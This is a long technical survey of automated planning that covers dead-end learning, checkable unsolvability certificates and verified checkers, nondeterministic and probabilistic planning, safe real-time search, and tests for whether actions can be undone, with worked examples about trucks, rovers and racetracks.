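A planner that learns from dead ends treats evidence very differently from a statistical detector. Steinmetz distinguishes inductive learning, which generalises from many examples and usually offers no guarantees, from deductive learning, which explains individual examples using a theory of the domain. Conflict-driven learning is deductive. The rover planner needed only one exhausted region, and it proved from the model that what it learned there also held for states it had not explored.

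An explanation guarantees soundness only if the planner does not generalise beyond what it has proved. Steinmetz notes that FAILSAFE, an earlier system by Jack Mostow and Neeraj Bhatnagar, was designed to learn overly general rules to discard more of the search. It therefore needed a way to relax them when they had ruled out every plan.

The proofs also depend on the model. Suppose the hub has a charger that the model omits. A rover at site 1 with one unit of energy could then drive to the hub and recharge, so the nogood would be a false alarm. More searching would not reveal the mistake, because every search would use the same model. If the model instead includes a road that is actually blocked, every nogood is still correct, because the real rover has fewer options than the planner assumed, but the planner may miss some dead ends.

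Finally, the planner makes its mistakes only in simulation. It can send the rover to site 1, find it stuck, and return to *s*₀ to consider the other drives. The planner has to explore every way out of a region before it learns anything, but an agent that cannot undo its actions can try only one. Without a model, the agent could not conclude from failing on that path that the others would have failed too.

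## How can someone else check the claim that no plan exists?

When a planner outputs a plan, anyone can check it by replaying it. A program called a plan validator starts in the initial state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and confirms that the goal facts hold at the end. How the planner found the plan doesn't matter. An answer of "unsolvable" can't be checked this way, because it is a claim about every possible sequence of actions.

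A planner can support its claim that no plan exists with an unsolvability certificate, a proof that a separate program can check. This is useful because such claims are sometimes wrong. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, tested a leading planner and found that it sometimes falsely reported that a task had no plan of a certain length. The method itself can also be flawed, and Eriksson and colleagues note that researchers have published several incorrect techniques for skipping redundant orderings of actions.

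### A set of states with no way out

In 2017, Eriksson and colleagues defined an inductive certificate as a set *S* of states that meets three conditions:

1. The initial state is in *S*.
2. No goal state is in *S*.
3. Every action that is applicable in a state in *S* leads to a state in *S*.

An inductive certificate is a trap that contains the initial state and no goal state. More generally, a trap that contains no goal state certifies that every state in it is a dead end.

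A certificate exists exactly when the task has no plan. If *S* is a certificate, the agent starts in *S*, no action takes it out, and *S* contains no goal state, so the agent never reaches the goal. Conversely, if the task has no plan, the set of all reachable states is a certificate. It includes the initial state, and it contains no goal state, because a reachable goal state would mean that there is a plan. No action leads out of the set, because any action applied in a reachable state leads to another reachable state.

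The set of reachable states may be enormous, but a certificate can also include unreachable states, which often makes the set much easier to describe.

### A certificate for the truck

The truck that has driven to D and back is in A with one unit of fuel and still has to visit B and C. Let *S* be the set of states with more required cities left to visit than units of fuel.

1. The truck has two cities left and one unit of fuel, so its current state is in *S*.
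2. A goal state has no required cities left, and the fuel level is never below zero, so no goal state is in *S*.
3. No drive can reduce the fuel shortfall, as the first section showed, so every drive from a state in *S* leads to another state in *S*.

The planner has to write *S* in a form that a program can test. Five rules are enough:

- fuel-3 is false
- fuel-2 is false
- fuel-1 and visited-B are not both true
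- fuel-1 and visited-C are not both true
- visited-B and visited-C are not both true.

A program can verify the third condition from these rules alone. They allow only drives that use the last unit of fuel. Before such a drive, fuel-1 is true, so the truck has visited neither B nor C. Afterwards, fuel-1 is false and the truck has visited at most one of the two, so all five rules still hold.

Of the 4,096 sets of facts in this model, 512 satisfy the rules. Some of the 512 are impossible states, but they don't invalidate the proof because they meet the conditions too.

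### Formats that a program can check quickly

Checking the conditions can be intractable if the planner may use any logical formula to describe *S*. Eriksson and colleagues identify three formats for which the checking time is polynomial in the size of the certificate and the task:

- A Horn formula is a list of rules that each say either "these facts are not all true" or "if these facts are true, so is that one".
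- A 2-CNF formula is a list of rules that each involve at most two facts.
- A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the facts. It asks the questions in a fixed order and merges identical parts of the chart.

The truck's five rules are both a Horn formula and a 2-CNF formula. The program checks the first condition by evaluating the formula in the initial state. For the second, it tests whether the formula contradicts the goal. For the third, it makes a copy of every fact to describe the state after an action. It then tests, for each action, whether the formula must hold afterwards if it held before.

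The best format depends on the task. If the truck has nine units of fuel and 20 cities to visit, a Horn formula for *S* needs more than 160,000 rules, because it needs a separate rule to exclude each group of eleven visited cities while the tank still holds nine units. A BDD can count the visited cities as it checks each one, which takes a few hundred nodes. In other cases the BDD is larger. The pairs of facts that *h*² finds unreachable always give a short list of Horn rules, but they may have no compact BDD.

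### How planners produce certificates

Many planners already compute most of what a certificate needs:

- An exhaustive search can output the set of states it has visited. If it works backwards from the goal, it can output all the states it has not reached.
- The delete relaxation finds facts that are out of reach. The certificate is the set of states in which all of them are false.
- The heuristic *h*ᵐ finds sets of facts that are out of reach together, and the certificate excludes every state that contains one. The truck's five rules come from *h*².
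- With pattern databases, and with the usual form of merge-and-shrink, the states at an infinite distance from the goal form a certificate. A single certificate covers every state that the heuristic discards.

A heuristic search combines these pieces by listing each state it has explored and adding a certificate for each state it discarded as a dead end. Every action from an explored state leads to another explored state or into one of the added certificates, so the union of all the pieces is an inductive certificate. The checker can verify this without building the union, by confirming that each action takes each piece into a single piece, either the same one or another.

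Trapper relies on *h*² to show that certain pairs of facts can never be true together, so a certificate for any trap it finds must prove this as well.

Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to Fast Downward and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks. The planner used A*, a standard algorithm that explores states in order of the cost so far plus the estimated cost to the goal. It had 30 minutes per task, and the checker had four hours. The table shows the number of tasks completed at each stage:

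| Heuristic | Proved unsolvable without certificates | Proved unsolvable with certificates | Certificates verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*ᵐᵃˣ | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

With *h*ᵐᵃˣ, the planner produced over a third fewer results when it also had to write certificates. One likely reason is that *h*ᵐᵃˣ may need a different certificate for each discarded state. Verification failed only when the checker ran out of time or memory. Checking time grew only slightly faster than certificate size.

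### Proofs in steps

A planner that uses both merge-and-shrink and *h*² cannot combine their certificates, because the first needs BDDs and the second needs lists of rules. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) therefore lets the planner write a proof in steps, and each step can use a different format.

The proofs are about "dead" states, which no plan passes through. These include all dead ends, as well as states that the agent cannot reach from the initial state. The main rules are:

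- The empty set is dead, and so is any union or subset of dead sets.
- A set is dead if it contains no goal state and every action from it leads back into the set or into another dead set.
- The task is unsolvable if the initial state is dead, or if all goal states are dead.

Further rules apply the same reasoning backwards, from a set of states to those that lead into it.

For the truck in A with one unit of fuel, the proof can start with the set *X* of states in which the tank is empty and B or C is unvisited. The truck can't drive in any of these states and none of them is a goal state, so *X* is dead. Every drive from the truck's current state leads into *X*, so the current state is dead too. Steinmetz and Hoffmann's planner uses a similar argument when it learns traps whose exits are known dead ends.

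The checker needs logic only for basic statements about particular sets, such as whether one set contains another. For every other step, it only confirms that the proof applies a rule correctly. If a proof is wrong, the checker can identify the step that fails.

Eriksson and colleagues ran the new system on 697 tasks from the same collection, with the same time limits:

| Planner | Proved unsolvable without a proof file | With a proof file | Proofs verified |
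|---|---|---|---|
| A* with *h*ᵐᵃˣ | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| A* with merge-and-shrink | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| A* with *h*² | 183 | 177 | 177 |
| A* with merge-and-shrink and *h*² | 204 | 199 | 195 |
| Steinmetz and Hoffmann's learning planner | 385 | 386 | 383 |

On these tasks, the older certificates gave 125 verified results with *h*ᵐᵃˣ and 163 with merge-and-shrink. The new proofs were often much smaller with merge-and-shrink. In one extreme case, the proof was 60 KiB and the older certificate was 19.2 GiB. The learning planner lost almost nothing, probably because its final heuristic already recognises the initial state as a dead end, so one short argument is enough.

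The checker at first rejected the learning planner's proofs in two domains. Eriksson and colleagues traced the problem to the planner's code, which computed a stronger heuristic than the published one. The code also used pairs of facts that can never be true together, which the proofs did not mention. The checker accepted the proofs once they included these pairs, confirming that the planner's answers had been correct.

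### Errors in the checker

A checker is usually much simpler than a planner, but it can also have bugs. In *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, Nicodemus (2026) found a critical bug in Helve, the C++ checker for the 2018 proof system. One of Helve's tests was supposed to check whether one set of actions was contained in another, but the code loaded the second set twice and compared it with itself, so the test always succeeded.

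This made false proofs possible. A proof could include the false statement that all of a task's actions belong to the empty set of actions. Since an empty set of actions leads nowhere, it would follow that the agent could never leave the initial state. In principle, this would "prove" any task unsolvable unless the initial state already satisfied the goal. Another restriction in Helve blocks the simplest version of the proof, but Nicodemus notes that modified versions can work for particular tasks.

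One remedy is a formally verified checker, which comes with a mathematical proof that it accepts only valid certificates. A program called a proof assistant checks every step of that proof. Nicodemus wrote a checker in the proof assistant Lean 4 and proved that if it accepts a certificate of unsolvability, the task has no plan. As of January 2026, the code for BDDs and the other formats was unfinished, so the checker could not yet process real certificates. The work also exposed a slip in Eriksson's 2019 thesis, where the formal definition of a dead state let the initial state count as dead even when a plan existed.

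In *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) instead verify the planner itself. They argue that even a long record of valid certificates does not prove a planner correct, because each certificate covers only one answer. Their Lean 4 version of A* comes with a proof that it finds a cheapest plan whenever one exists, if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. Its reports that no plan exists therefore need no certificate. But Nicodemus points out that verified planners take a long time to write and tend to be slower. Any change to the code also means changing the proof.

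### Certificates that can count

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, describe certificates that use a proof format from other areas of computer science, for which verified checkers already exist. Their statements are pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that can be 0 or 1. If a true fact counts as 1 and a false fact as 0, a single inequality can replace the truck's five rules:

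fuel-1 + 2 × fuel-2 + 3 × fuel-3 + visited-B + visited-C ≤ 1

The left side adds the units of fuel to the number of required cities visited. No drive can raise this total, and a goal state has a total of at least 2. For 20 cities and nine units of fuel, one inequality of the same kind with a limit of 19 is enough.

These certificates can also show that a plan is optimal. They describe pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it. The planner proves that the description holds for the initial state at cost 0, that every action preserves it, and that it never holds for a goal state at a cost below some bound *B*. Every plan must then cost at least *B*, so a plan that costs exactly *B* is optimal. If the description excludes goal states at any cost, as in the truck example, the task has no plan.

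Dold and colleagues show how A* can write such proofs while it searches, with either *h*ᵐᵃˣ or pattern databases. They calculate that this multiplies the planner's running time by at most a constant factor. They report no experiments, and Nicodemus knew of no implementation in January 2026, so the practical overhead is unknown.

### Actions that take time

In temporal planning, actions can have durations and can overlap. In one benchmark task, an agent has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a single match. The match burns for five seconds, each repair takes two seconds, and the agent can mend only one fuse at a time, so it can mend at most two.

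Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, certify such tasks without changing any planner. Their system works as follows:

1. A verified program translates the task into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks.
2. An ordinary, unverified model checker searches for a way to reach the goal in the network. If there is none, it outputs a certificate.
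3. A verified program checks the certificate.

Wang and Abdulaziz used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that every valid plan corresponds to a run of the network that reaches the goal, so if no such run exists, there is no valid plan. The translation is a relaxation because it checks some numeric conditions only at the start and end of an action. It can therefore fail to identify an unsolvable task, but it cannot certify a solvable task as unsolvable.

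With 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory per task, the system proved 75 of 397 benchmark tasks unsolvable. Unverified tools proved between 2 and 146 unsolvable. The system proved more than the model checker UPPAAL (66), but fewer than the planners OPTIC (106) and TAMER (112 in its better version). The system ran out of memory on 135 tasks.

The code and proofs come to about 43,000 lines. AI models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the system to numeric variables. Isabelle checks every step of a proof, so users do not have to trust whoever wrote it, human or AI. They do have to make sure that the theorem proved is the one they need.

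### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate applies only to the task that the checker reads, which may differ from the one a person wrote. People usually describe actions in general terms, such as "drive from any city to any other", and a program then generates the individual facts and actions. Wang and Abdulaziz have not yet verified the program that does this in their system. Helve reads a version of the task that Fast Downward has translated, so a mistake in the translation could lead to a valid certificate for the wrong task.

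The model may also be wrong about the world, as when the rover's model in the previous section left out a charger. If the modeller left out a petrol station in D, the truck's certificate would still pass all three tests, because the third test covers only the actions in the model.

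## How do planners stay out of dead ends when outcomes are uncertain or they must act at once?

The certificates in the previous section assume that each action has exactly one result. If a drive can also end in a flat tyre, a plan that reaches the goal when nothing goes wrong may leave the driver stranded. Sometimes the driver also has to set off before the planner has found a complete plan or proved that none exists.

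### Policies that allow for bad luck

A nondeterministic action has several possible outcomes. The agent cannot choose between them, but it can see which one has occurred. Because the next step may depend on that outcome, the planner looks for a policy, which assigns an action to each state the agent may enter. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of solution:

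- A weak plan reaches the goal if the outcomes are favourable.
- A strong plan reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps, whatever the outcomes.
- A strong cyclic policy may return to earlier states, but from every state it can lead to, it can still reach the goal.

In a test domain called Acrobatics, an acrobat must cross a beam whose only ladder is at the near end. An acrobat who walks along the beam may fall but can then go back to the ladder and try again. Jumping over a segment is quicker, but the acrobat may break a leg and be unable to move. A weak plan may include jumps. There is no strong plan, because the acrobat could fall any number of times. The strong cyclic policy is to walk and to climb back up after each fall.

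Retrying works only if the acrobat does not fall on every attempt. Planners therefore assume fairness, meaning that if the agent keeps taking the same action in the same state, each possible outcome keeps occurring. Under this assumption, a strong cyclic policy eventually reaches the goal. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) describes an algorithm that returns such a policy if one exists and otherwise reports failure.

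In strong cyclic planning, the term "dead end" is broader and covers any state from which no strong cyclic policy exists. The agent might still reach the goal from such a state with luck.

### Deleting actions until nothing changes

*Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* gives an exact algorithm for finding these dead ends. It starts with no states marked and works as follows:

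1. In every unmarked state, delete each action that has a marked state among its possible outcomes.
2. Mark every state that has no path to the goal through the remaining actions. A path may use any of an action's outcomes.
3. Repeat both steps until there is nothing new to mark.

Suppose a rover has to get from its camp to a base:

| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Camp (start) | climb | ridge |
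| Camp (start) | go round | valley |
| Valley | cross | base, or back to camp |
| Ridge | descend | base, or crater |
| Crater | none | none |
| Base (goal) | none needed | none |

In the first pass, the algorithm deletes nothing and marks the crater, the only state with no path to the base. In the second, it deletes "descend", which may lead to the crater. The ridge now has no actions left, so the algorithm marks it too. In the third, it deletes "climb", which leads to the ridge. The camp still has a path through the valley, so the algorithm finds nothing new to mark and stops. The remaining actions form a strong cyclic policy, in which the agent goes round, crosses, and starts again if the crossing fails.

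Tests for ordinary tasks can miss dead ends like the ridge. Many planners use the all-outcomes relaxation, which lets the planner choose each action's outcome. Any dead end in the relaxation is also a dead end in the real task. But in the relaxation the rover can choose a successful descent, so the ridge does not count as a dead end.

The algorithm loses no solutions when it deletes an action that may lead to a dead end, because no strong cyclic policy can contain such an action. When it stops, every unmarked state has a path to the goal, and no remaining action leads to a marked state. The agent can therefore always follow the shortest remaining path. If an outcome takes it off that path, it is in another unmarked state, which also has a path to the goal.

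The paper also proves that, for suitable classes of tasks, a general policy for the relaxed tasks solves the nondeterministic ones too if the policy avoids every action that may lead to a dead end. In these classes, a planner that can recognise dead ends can treat the rest of the problem as ordinary planning. Recognising them exactly still takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to list every state.

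### Forbidden actions in PRP

Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2012), in *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance*, introduced PRP, a planner that looks for dead ends only where its own plans might lead:

1. Find a plan in the all-outcomes relaxation and add its actions to the policy.
2. For each of these actions, consider the outcomes that the plan did not count on. If the policy does not cover the resulting state, plan from there as well.
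3. If there is no plan from one of these states, record it as a dead end.
4. Work out which actions could lead to the recorded dead ends, forbid them, and start again with an empty policy.

PRP reduces each dead end to a partial state, which keeps only the facts that the delete relaxation needs to detect it. If PRP forbade actions only in the exact states it had met, it would have to start again very often. From each partial state, PRP works backwards through every outcome that could produce it. Each result is a forbidden state-action pair, made up of a set of conditions and an action that the agent must not take while they hold. The conditions are the action's preconditions, plus any part of the partial state that the outcome does not bring about.

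In the Triangle Tireworld domain, a car crosses a network of towns. Any drive may cause a flat tyre, and only some towns have a spare. Suppose PRP finds that the car is stuck in town Y with a flat tyre and no spare. Spares in other towns make no difference, so PRP drops those facts. Driving from X to Y can leave the car in Y with a flat tyre, but it can't remove a spare from Y, so the spare must have been missing before the drive. PRP therefore forbids driving from X to Y whenever Y has no spare. The ban applies wherever the other spares are, and PRP derives a similar one for every other road into Y.

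A planner forbids an action if any of its possible outcomes is a dead end. If every action in a state is forbidden, that state is a dead end too. The planner then forbids any action that could lead to it, and so works backwards through earlier states, as in the elimination algorithm.

With 30 minutes per problem, PRP solved 378 of 415 problems or proved that they had no strong cyclic policy. FIP, the best earlier planner, did so for 289. In Triangle Tireworld, where problems are numbered by size, PRP solved number 35, while the previous record was number 17. Avoiding dead ends accounts for only part of this improvement, because PRP also stores its policy in terms of partial states, which lets one rule cover many situations.

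PRP's successor, PR2, offers clearer evidence, because *PRP Rebooted* reports what happened when its developers switched off one technique at a time. Three of these techniques concern dead ends:

- Before PR2 adopts a plan, it checks whether any unexpected outcome leads straight to a dead end that it can detect.
- When it finds a dead end, it immediately abandons the state before it and everything that follows from that state, instead of continuing to build a policy it will have to discard.
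- Its distance estimate includes a penalty for actions that may be forbidden.

PR2 does not exclude these last actions from its estimate altogether, because doing so could make a solvable state look like a dead end. The delete relaxation does not show whether an action's forbidding conditions will still hold when the agent needs that action.

The tests covered 800 problems from 18 domains, with an hour per problem and equal weight for each domain. PR2 scored 17.75 out of 18, PRP 13.65 and the next best planner 11.34. Switching off the new distance estimate lowered PR2's score by 2.8 points, and switching off the check for nearby dead ends lowered it by 1.6. Abandoning doomed parts of the policy early added 0.7 points, all from one domain.

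### SixthSense

PRP generalises from one dead end at a time, whereas an earlier program, SixthSense (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010), looks for what many dead ends have in common. SixthSense is an addition to planners for tasks whose outcomes have known probabilities. It looks for dead ends in the ordinary sense, states from which the agent cannot reach the goal even with luck.

Dead-end detection is most useful when a dead end still has applicable actions. In the Drive domain, the driver must reach a destination alive, but the rules let a dead driver keep driving. Without a good detector, a planner can explore routes that continue after the driver's death for a long time.

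SixthSense learns nogoods in four steps:

1. It runs FF to find some successful plans, and works out which facts each plan, or the last part of it, needs at the start. A state that contains all the facts in one of these sets cannot be a dead end.
2. It builds a candidate nogood that contradicts at least one fact in each set. Where it has a choice, it favours facts that are common in the dead ends the planner has already met.
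3. It tests the candidate on artificial states. In each of them, the candidate holds and one goal fact is false, but every other fact is both true and false at once. If the goal is out of reach even from these states, the candidate is a true nogood.
4. It removes facts from the nogood one at a time, as long as the proof still works.

The second step is statistical, so its guesses can be wrong. The third step tests these candidates and keeps only true nogoods. Because the test runs in polynomial time, it also rejects some valid candidates. Kolobov and colleagues prove that deciding exactly whether a set of facts is a nogood is PSPACE-complete.

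In Drive, SixthSense needed only ten dead ends to learn that every state with a dead driver is a dead end. A dozen or two nogoods could typically represent all the dead ends in a competition problem, even if there were millions of them. On large problems in three domains, SixthSense cut planning time by 30–50% and memory use by up to 90%. Some problems fitted into the 2 GB memory limit only when the planner used it. It slightly slowed the planner on some small problems that took only a few seconds. It almost never took more than 10% of the total running time, and on the largest problems it took less than 0.5%.

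### When every policy carries some risk

Sometimes no policy reaches the goal with certainty. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that the usual aim of minimising expected cost does not work in this case. An agent in a dead end accumulates cost forever, so every policy with some chance of ending there has infinite expected cost, and the planner cannot use expected cost to tell a small risk of a dead end from a large one.

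One solution is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, and to use cost only to choose between policies with the same probability. If *P*(*s*) is the best achievable probability from state *s*, then *P*(*s*) = 1 in a goal state, and elsewhere

*P*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *P*(*s*′)

where *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. A dead end is a state where *P*(*s*) = 0.

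The other solution is to charge a finite penalty *D* for failure. Charging it only in dead ends can give odd results. A state with an expensive action and a tiny chance of success could then have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state and pay *D*. If *C*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of action *a* in state *s*, the lowest expected cost from a state that is not a goal is

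*J*(*s*) = min { *D*, min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *J*(*s*′)] }

In an example from the paper, an agent has two actions. The risky one costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. The reliable one costs 3 and always leads to the goal. An agent that maximises its chance of success always takes the reliable action, but an agent that minimises expected cost chooses according to the penalty:

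| Penalty *D* | Expected cost of risky action (1 + *D*/2) | Cost of reliable action | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 3 | give up at once, for 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3 | risky action |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | either action |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3 | reliable action |

Kolobov and colleagues prove that every task has a finite penalty threshold above which the two methods choose the same policies. The threshold here is 4. They know of no principled way to find a large enough penalty in advance, but 500 was enough for all the problems they tested, and it made the penalty method at least ten times faster than maximising probability. Maximising probability takes longer partly because its equation can have false solutions. Two states that lead only to each other satisfy it with any shared value of *P*, so the planner has to check for such loops.

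The right choice depends on how bad failure would be. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a concertgoer who would lose only the price of the ticket by missing the show, and so may sensibly risk a cheap flight with a tight connection. For an ascent of Mount Everest, where failure may mean death, they recommend maximising the probability of success. That can make an agent accept a much higher cost for a small gain in probability. It would choose a route that costs 100 and succeeds 91% of the time over one that costs 1 and succeeds 90% of the time. With a finite penalty *D*, it would do so only if *D* were above 9,900.

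Neither method distinguishes between kinds of failure. Both treat a climber who goes home for good the same as one who dies on the way, because neither climber reaches the summit. If the difference matters, the modeller has to include it in the goal or the costs.

### Why the absence of an alarm is not enough

PRP avoids dead ends by preparing its policy in advance. When Muise and colleagues made it act without preparation, it consistently failed in Forest, a domain with many dead ends. In this mode, PRP ignores its forbidden state-action pairs and replans only when it reaches an unexpected state.

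An acting agent might instead run a sound dead-end detector before each step. But the detector may miss one, and the agent, unlike a searching planner, cannot go back and try another branch, so it needs evidence that the next state is safe.

Suppose the truck has driven to D and has two units of fuel left. If it returns to A, it can no longer visit both B and C, but the delete relaxation does not identify this dead end. A driver who requires a complete route from A before setting off will stay at D, because the planner will find no such route. This rule may make the driver reject a safe road when the search runs out of time, but it prevents the driver from entering a dead end just because a detector missed it.

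Finding a complete route to the goal often takes too long, so Cserna and colleagues require only a route to a state that the user has identified as safe. In their racetrack domain, where a car can change its speed by only one unit per step in each direction, a state is safe if the car has stopped. In their traffic domain, where the agent crosses a grid full of moving obstacles, a state is safe if the agent is inside a bunker. They call a state "comfortable" if it is safe or the agent knows a route from it to a safe state.

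Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019), in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, add that it is often easier to prove that a state is safe than that it is a dead end. One safe successor proves a state safe, but proving a dead end requires showing that every successor is also a dead end. The search may run out of time before it proves either, and the agent then has to treat the state as unproven.

### Planning with a deadline

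The 2018 experiments began with LSS-LRTA*, a standard method that explores a limited number of states around the agent, heads for the most promising state at the edge of that area, and then searches again. It always reaches the goal eventually if there are finitely many states and no dead ends. But in the racetrack and traffic domains, it often crashed, even when it could explore 1,000 states before each decision.

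Cserna and colleagues then tried two simple changes. The first version recorded any safe states the search found and preferred routes through them. It crashed less often but was still unreliable. The second began by searching for safe states in all directions, up to ten steps ahead. It was also much safer than LSS-LRTA*, but it slowed the car because a fast car needs more than ten steps to stop.

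Their main method, SafeRTS, looks for safety only where the agent might want to go:

1. It searches towards the goal for a short time.
2. It takes the most promising state at the edge of the explored area and looks for a way from there to a safe state. An estimate of the distance to safety guides this search.
3. If it succeeds, it records the states on that route as comfortable. If not, it doubles the time allowed for the next attempt. It then returns to step 1.
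4. When it must act, it picks the best route that includes a comfortable state and moves to the last such state on it. If there is no such route, the agent stays where it is, if it can.

SafeRTS never failed in the 100 traffic problems or on the three racetracks. In traffic, it reached the goal almost as quickly as an agent with a complete optimal plan, even without counting the time needed to compute that plan.

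A variant of SafeRTS that moves only to safe states is guaranteed to reach the goal if, among other conditions, the agent starts in a safe state, can wait in any safe state, and can reach the goal from every safe state. The racetrack meets the last condition as long as obstacles do not completely block the goal. The traffic domain may not meet it, because moving obstacles could keep the agent in its bunker forever. The method also assumes that each action has a single outcome. If outcomes were uncertain, the agent would need a way to safety from every possible outcome of an action.

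No method with a fixed deadline can avoid dead ends in every problem. Cserna and colleagues describe a fork where one road leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, but the two look identical as far as the planner can search before the deadline. Whichever road the planner chooses could be the dead end.

The 2019 paper tests how much time a planner should spend on safety. In its Airspace domain, an aircraft flies faster the higher it is, but obstacles can appear at every altitude except the two lowest, which count as safe. With obstacles in 5% of the cells, 95% of states at altitude 3 had a way down to safety, and finding it took four search steps on average. At altitude 19, only 6% had one, and finding it took 68 steps.

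Cserna and colleagues prove that finishing exploration before looking for safe routes is more efficient than alternating between the two, as SafeRTS does. In Airspace, exploring first let the aircraft fly faster, but on the racetrack SafeRTS reached the goal sooner when planning time was short. Remembering proven dead ends saved at most 2.5% of the search steps.

In a version of Airspace with fewer obstacles, the aircraft flew faster when the planner spent 90% rather than 50% of its time looking for safe routes, because the planner could then find ways down from greater heights. This change and a slightly greedier search towards the goal together doubled the aircraft's average speed.

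## How can a planner tell whether an action can be undone, and which options it closes?

Cserna and colleagues' planners need a user to specify which states are safe. A planner may not need that information if it can find a way to undo each action, because only an irreversible action can take the agent from an alive state into a dead end (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, 2021).

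### Undo plans

An action is reversible in a state *s* if some sequence of actions leads from the resulting state back to *s*. If the planner knows *s*, finding such a sequence is an ordinary planning task with *s* as the goal. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, study the harder case where the planner does not know *s*. They propose building a library of undo plans in advance, so that an agent can look one up when something goes wrong.

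An undo plan is more useful if the action is universally reversible, meaning that it can be undone in every state where it is applicable. It is also more useful if the action is uniformly reversible over a set of states, meaning that the same sequence of actions undoes it in all of them. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) proposed uniform reversibility.

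Chrpa and colleagues illustrate both with a delivery truck on one-way roads. Suppose the roads run from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. The truck is in A with one package on board, and another package is waiting in B. These are the effects of driving to B and then undoing it:

| Action | Truck | First package | Second package |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | A | on the truck | B |
| drive from A to B | B | on the truck | B |
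| drive from B to C | C | on the truck | B |
| drive from C to A | A | on the truck | B |

The last row matches the first. None of the drives depends on the packages or unloads them, so the same two drives undo the first one wherever the packages are. Driving from A to B is therefore universally and uniformly reversible.

Without the road from C to A, a truck that drives from A to B can only go on to C, where it is stuck. Loading and unloading packages does not move the truck, so driving from A to B is now irreversible in every state.

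In both cases, the planner can ignore the packages. Chrpa and colleagues prove that a similar shortcut works for any action that changes only variables mentioned in its preconditions. The planner keeps just those variables and looks for a way back:

- If there is a way back that uses only actions involving these variables, the action is universally and uniformly reversible.
- If there is no way back even when the planner ignores every condition on other variables, the action is irreversible in every state.

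Whether an action can be undone may depend on the state. If a truck can enter a city only when no other vehicle is there, it can return through city C only while C is empty.

Sometimes an action can be undone in every state, but no single plan works for all of them. In the Satellite domain, undoing "switch off" requires switching the instrument back on, which erases its calibration. The satellite must then turn to a calibration target, recalibrate and turn back. The turns it needs depend on where it was pointing.

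Checking reversibility is as hard as planning. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier proof that adds two actions to an arbitrary planning task. The first applies only in a special blank state and sets up the task's initial state. The second applies only in a goal state and restores the blank state, so the first action is reversible exactly when the original task has a plan. Checking reversibility is PSPACE-complete when each action has one outcome, and EXPTIME-complete when actions have several outcomes and the agent needs a guaranteed way back.

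Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extend the question of whether an action can be undone to general action descriptions, such as "drive from any city to any other", and find that some versions are undecidable. In hierarchical planning, where a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones, undoing an action may also require the agent to restore its list of remaining tasks. Med, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *Reversibility and Reachability in HTN Planning*, show that when tasks have a fixed order, deciding whether an action can be undone in this sense is also as hard as planning.

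### Searching for an undo plan in advance

Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, developed a way to check an action before an agent takes it. They use contingent planning, in which the planner does not know the full state but can include observations in its plan and branch on the results. The method works as follows:

1. Consider every state that the action could lead to. The facts that the action requires or changes are known, and all other facts are unknown.
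2. For each unknown fact, record whether it was true before the action and whether its current value still matches.
3. Search for a plan that restores the action's preconditions and makes every other fact match its earlier value.

If an action's preconditions do not specify the earlier value of a fact that the action sets, the planner runs a separate search for each possible earlier value. The action is universally reversible exactly when all these searches succeed.

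The test also covers impossible states, which can make a reversible action appear irreversible. In a bartending domain, picking up a glass normally undoes putting it down, but it cannot restore an impossible state in which the glass was both in the bartender's hand and on the table. Daum and colleagues therefore exclude states containing pairs of facts that can never be true together.

They also define a weaker property, calling an action rectifiable if the agent can always get back to a state where everything that was true before is true again, possibly along with other facts. For example, rewinding a film permanently adds the fact "film rewound" and deletes one fact, which the agent can restore by resetting the counter. The extra fact does no harm if goals and preconditions never require a fact to be false.

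Daum and colleagues tested for rectifiability in 35 benchmark domains, with ten minutes and 4 GB of memory per test. In nine domains, checking for a single action that reverses each effect was enough. In four, the planner found longer undo plans, usually in under a second, but the plan to undo "switch off" in the Satellite domain took over four minutes to find and contained 20 ordinary actions and six observations.

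If no plan can undo an action, the resulting state is a dead end for the goal of restoring the earlier state, so methods for detecting dead ends apply. In 17 domains, the planner proved that many actions were not universally rectifiable. Preprocessing or an infinite heuristic value settled 99% of these negative results, and only 1% needed a search.

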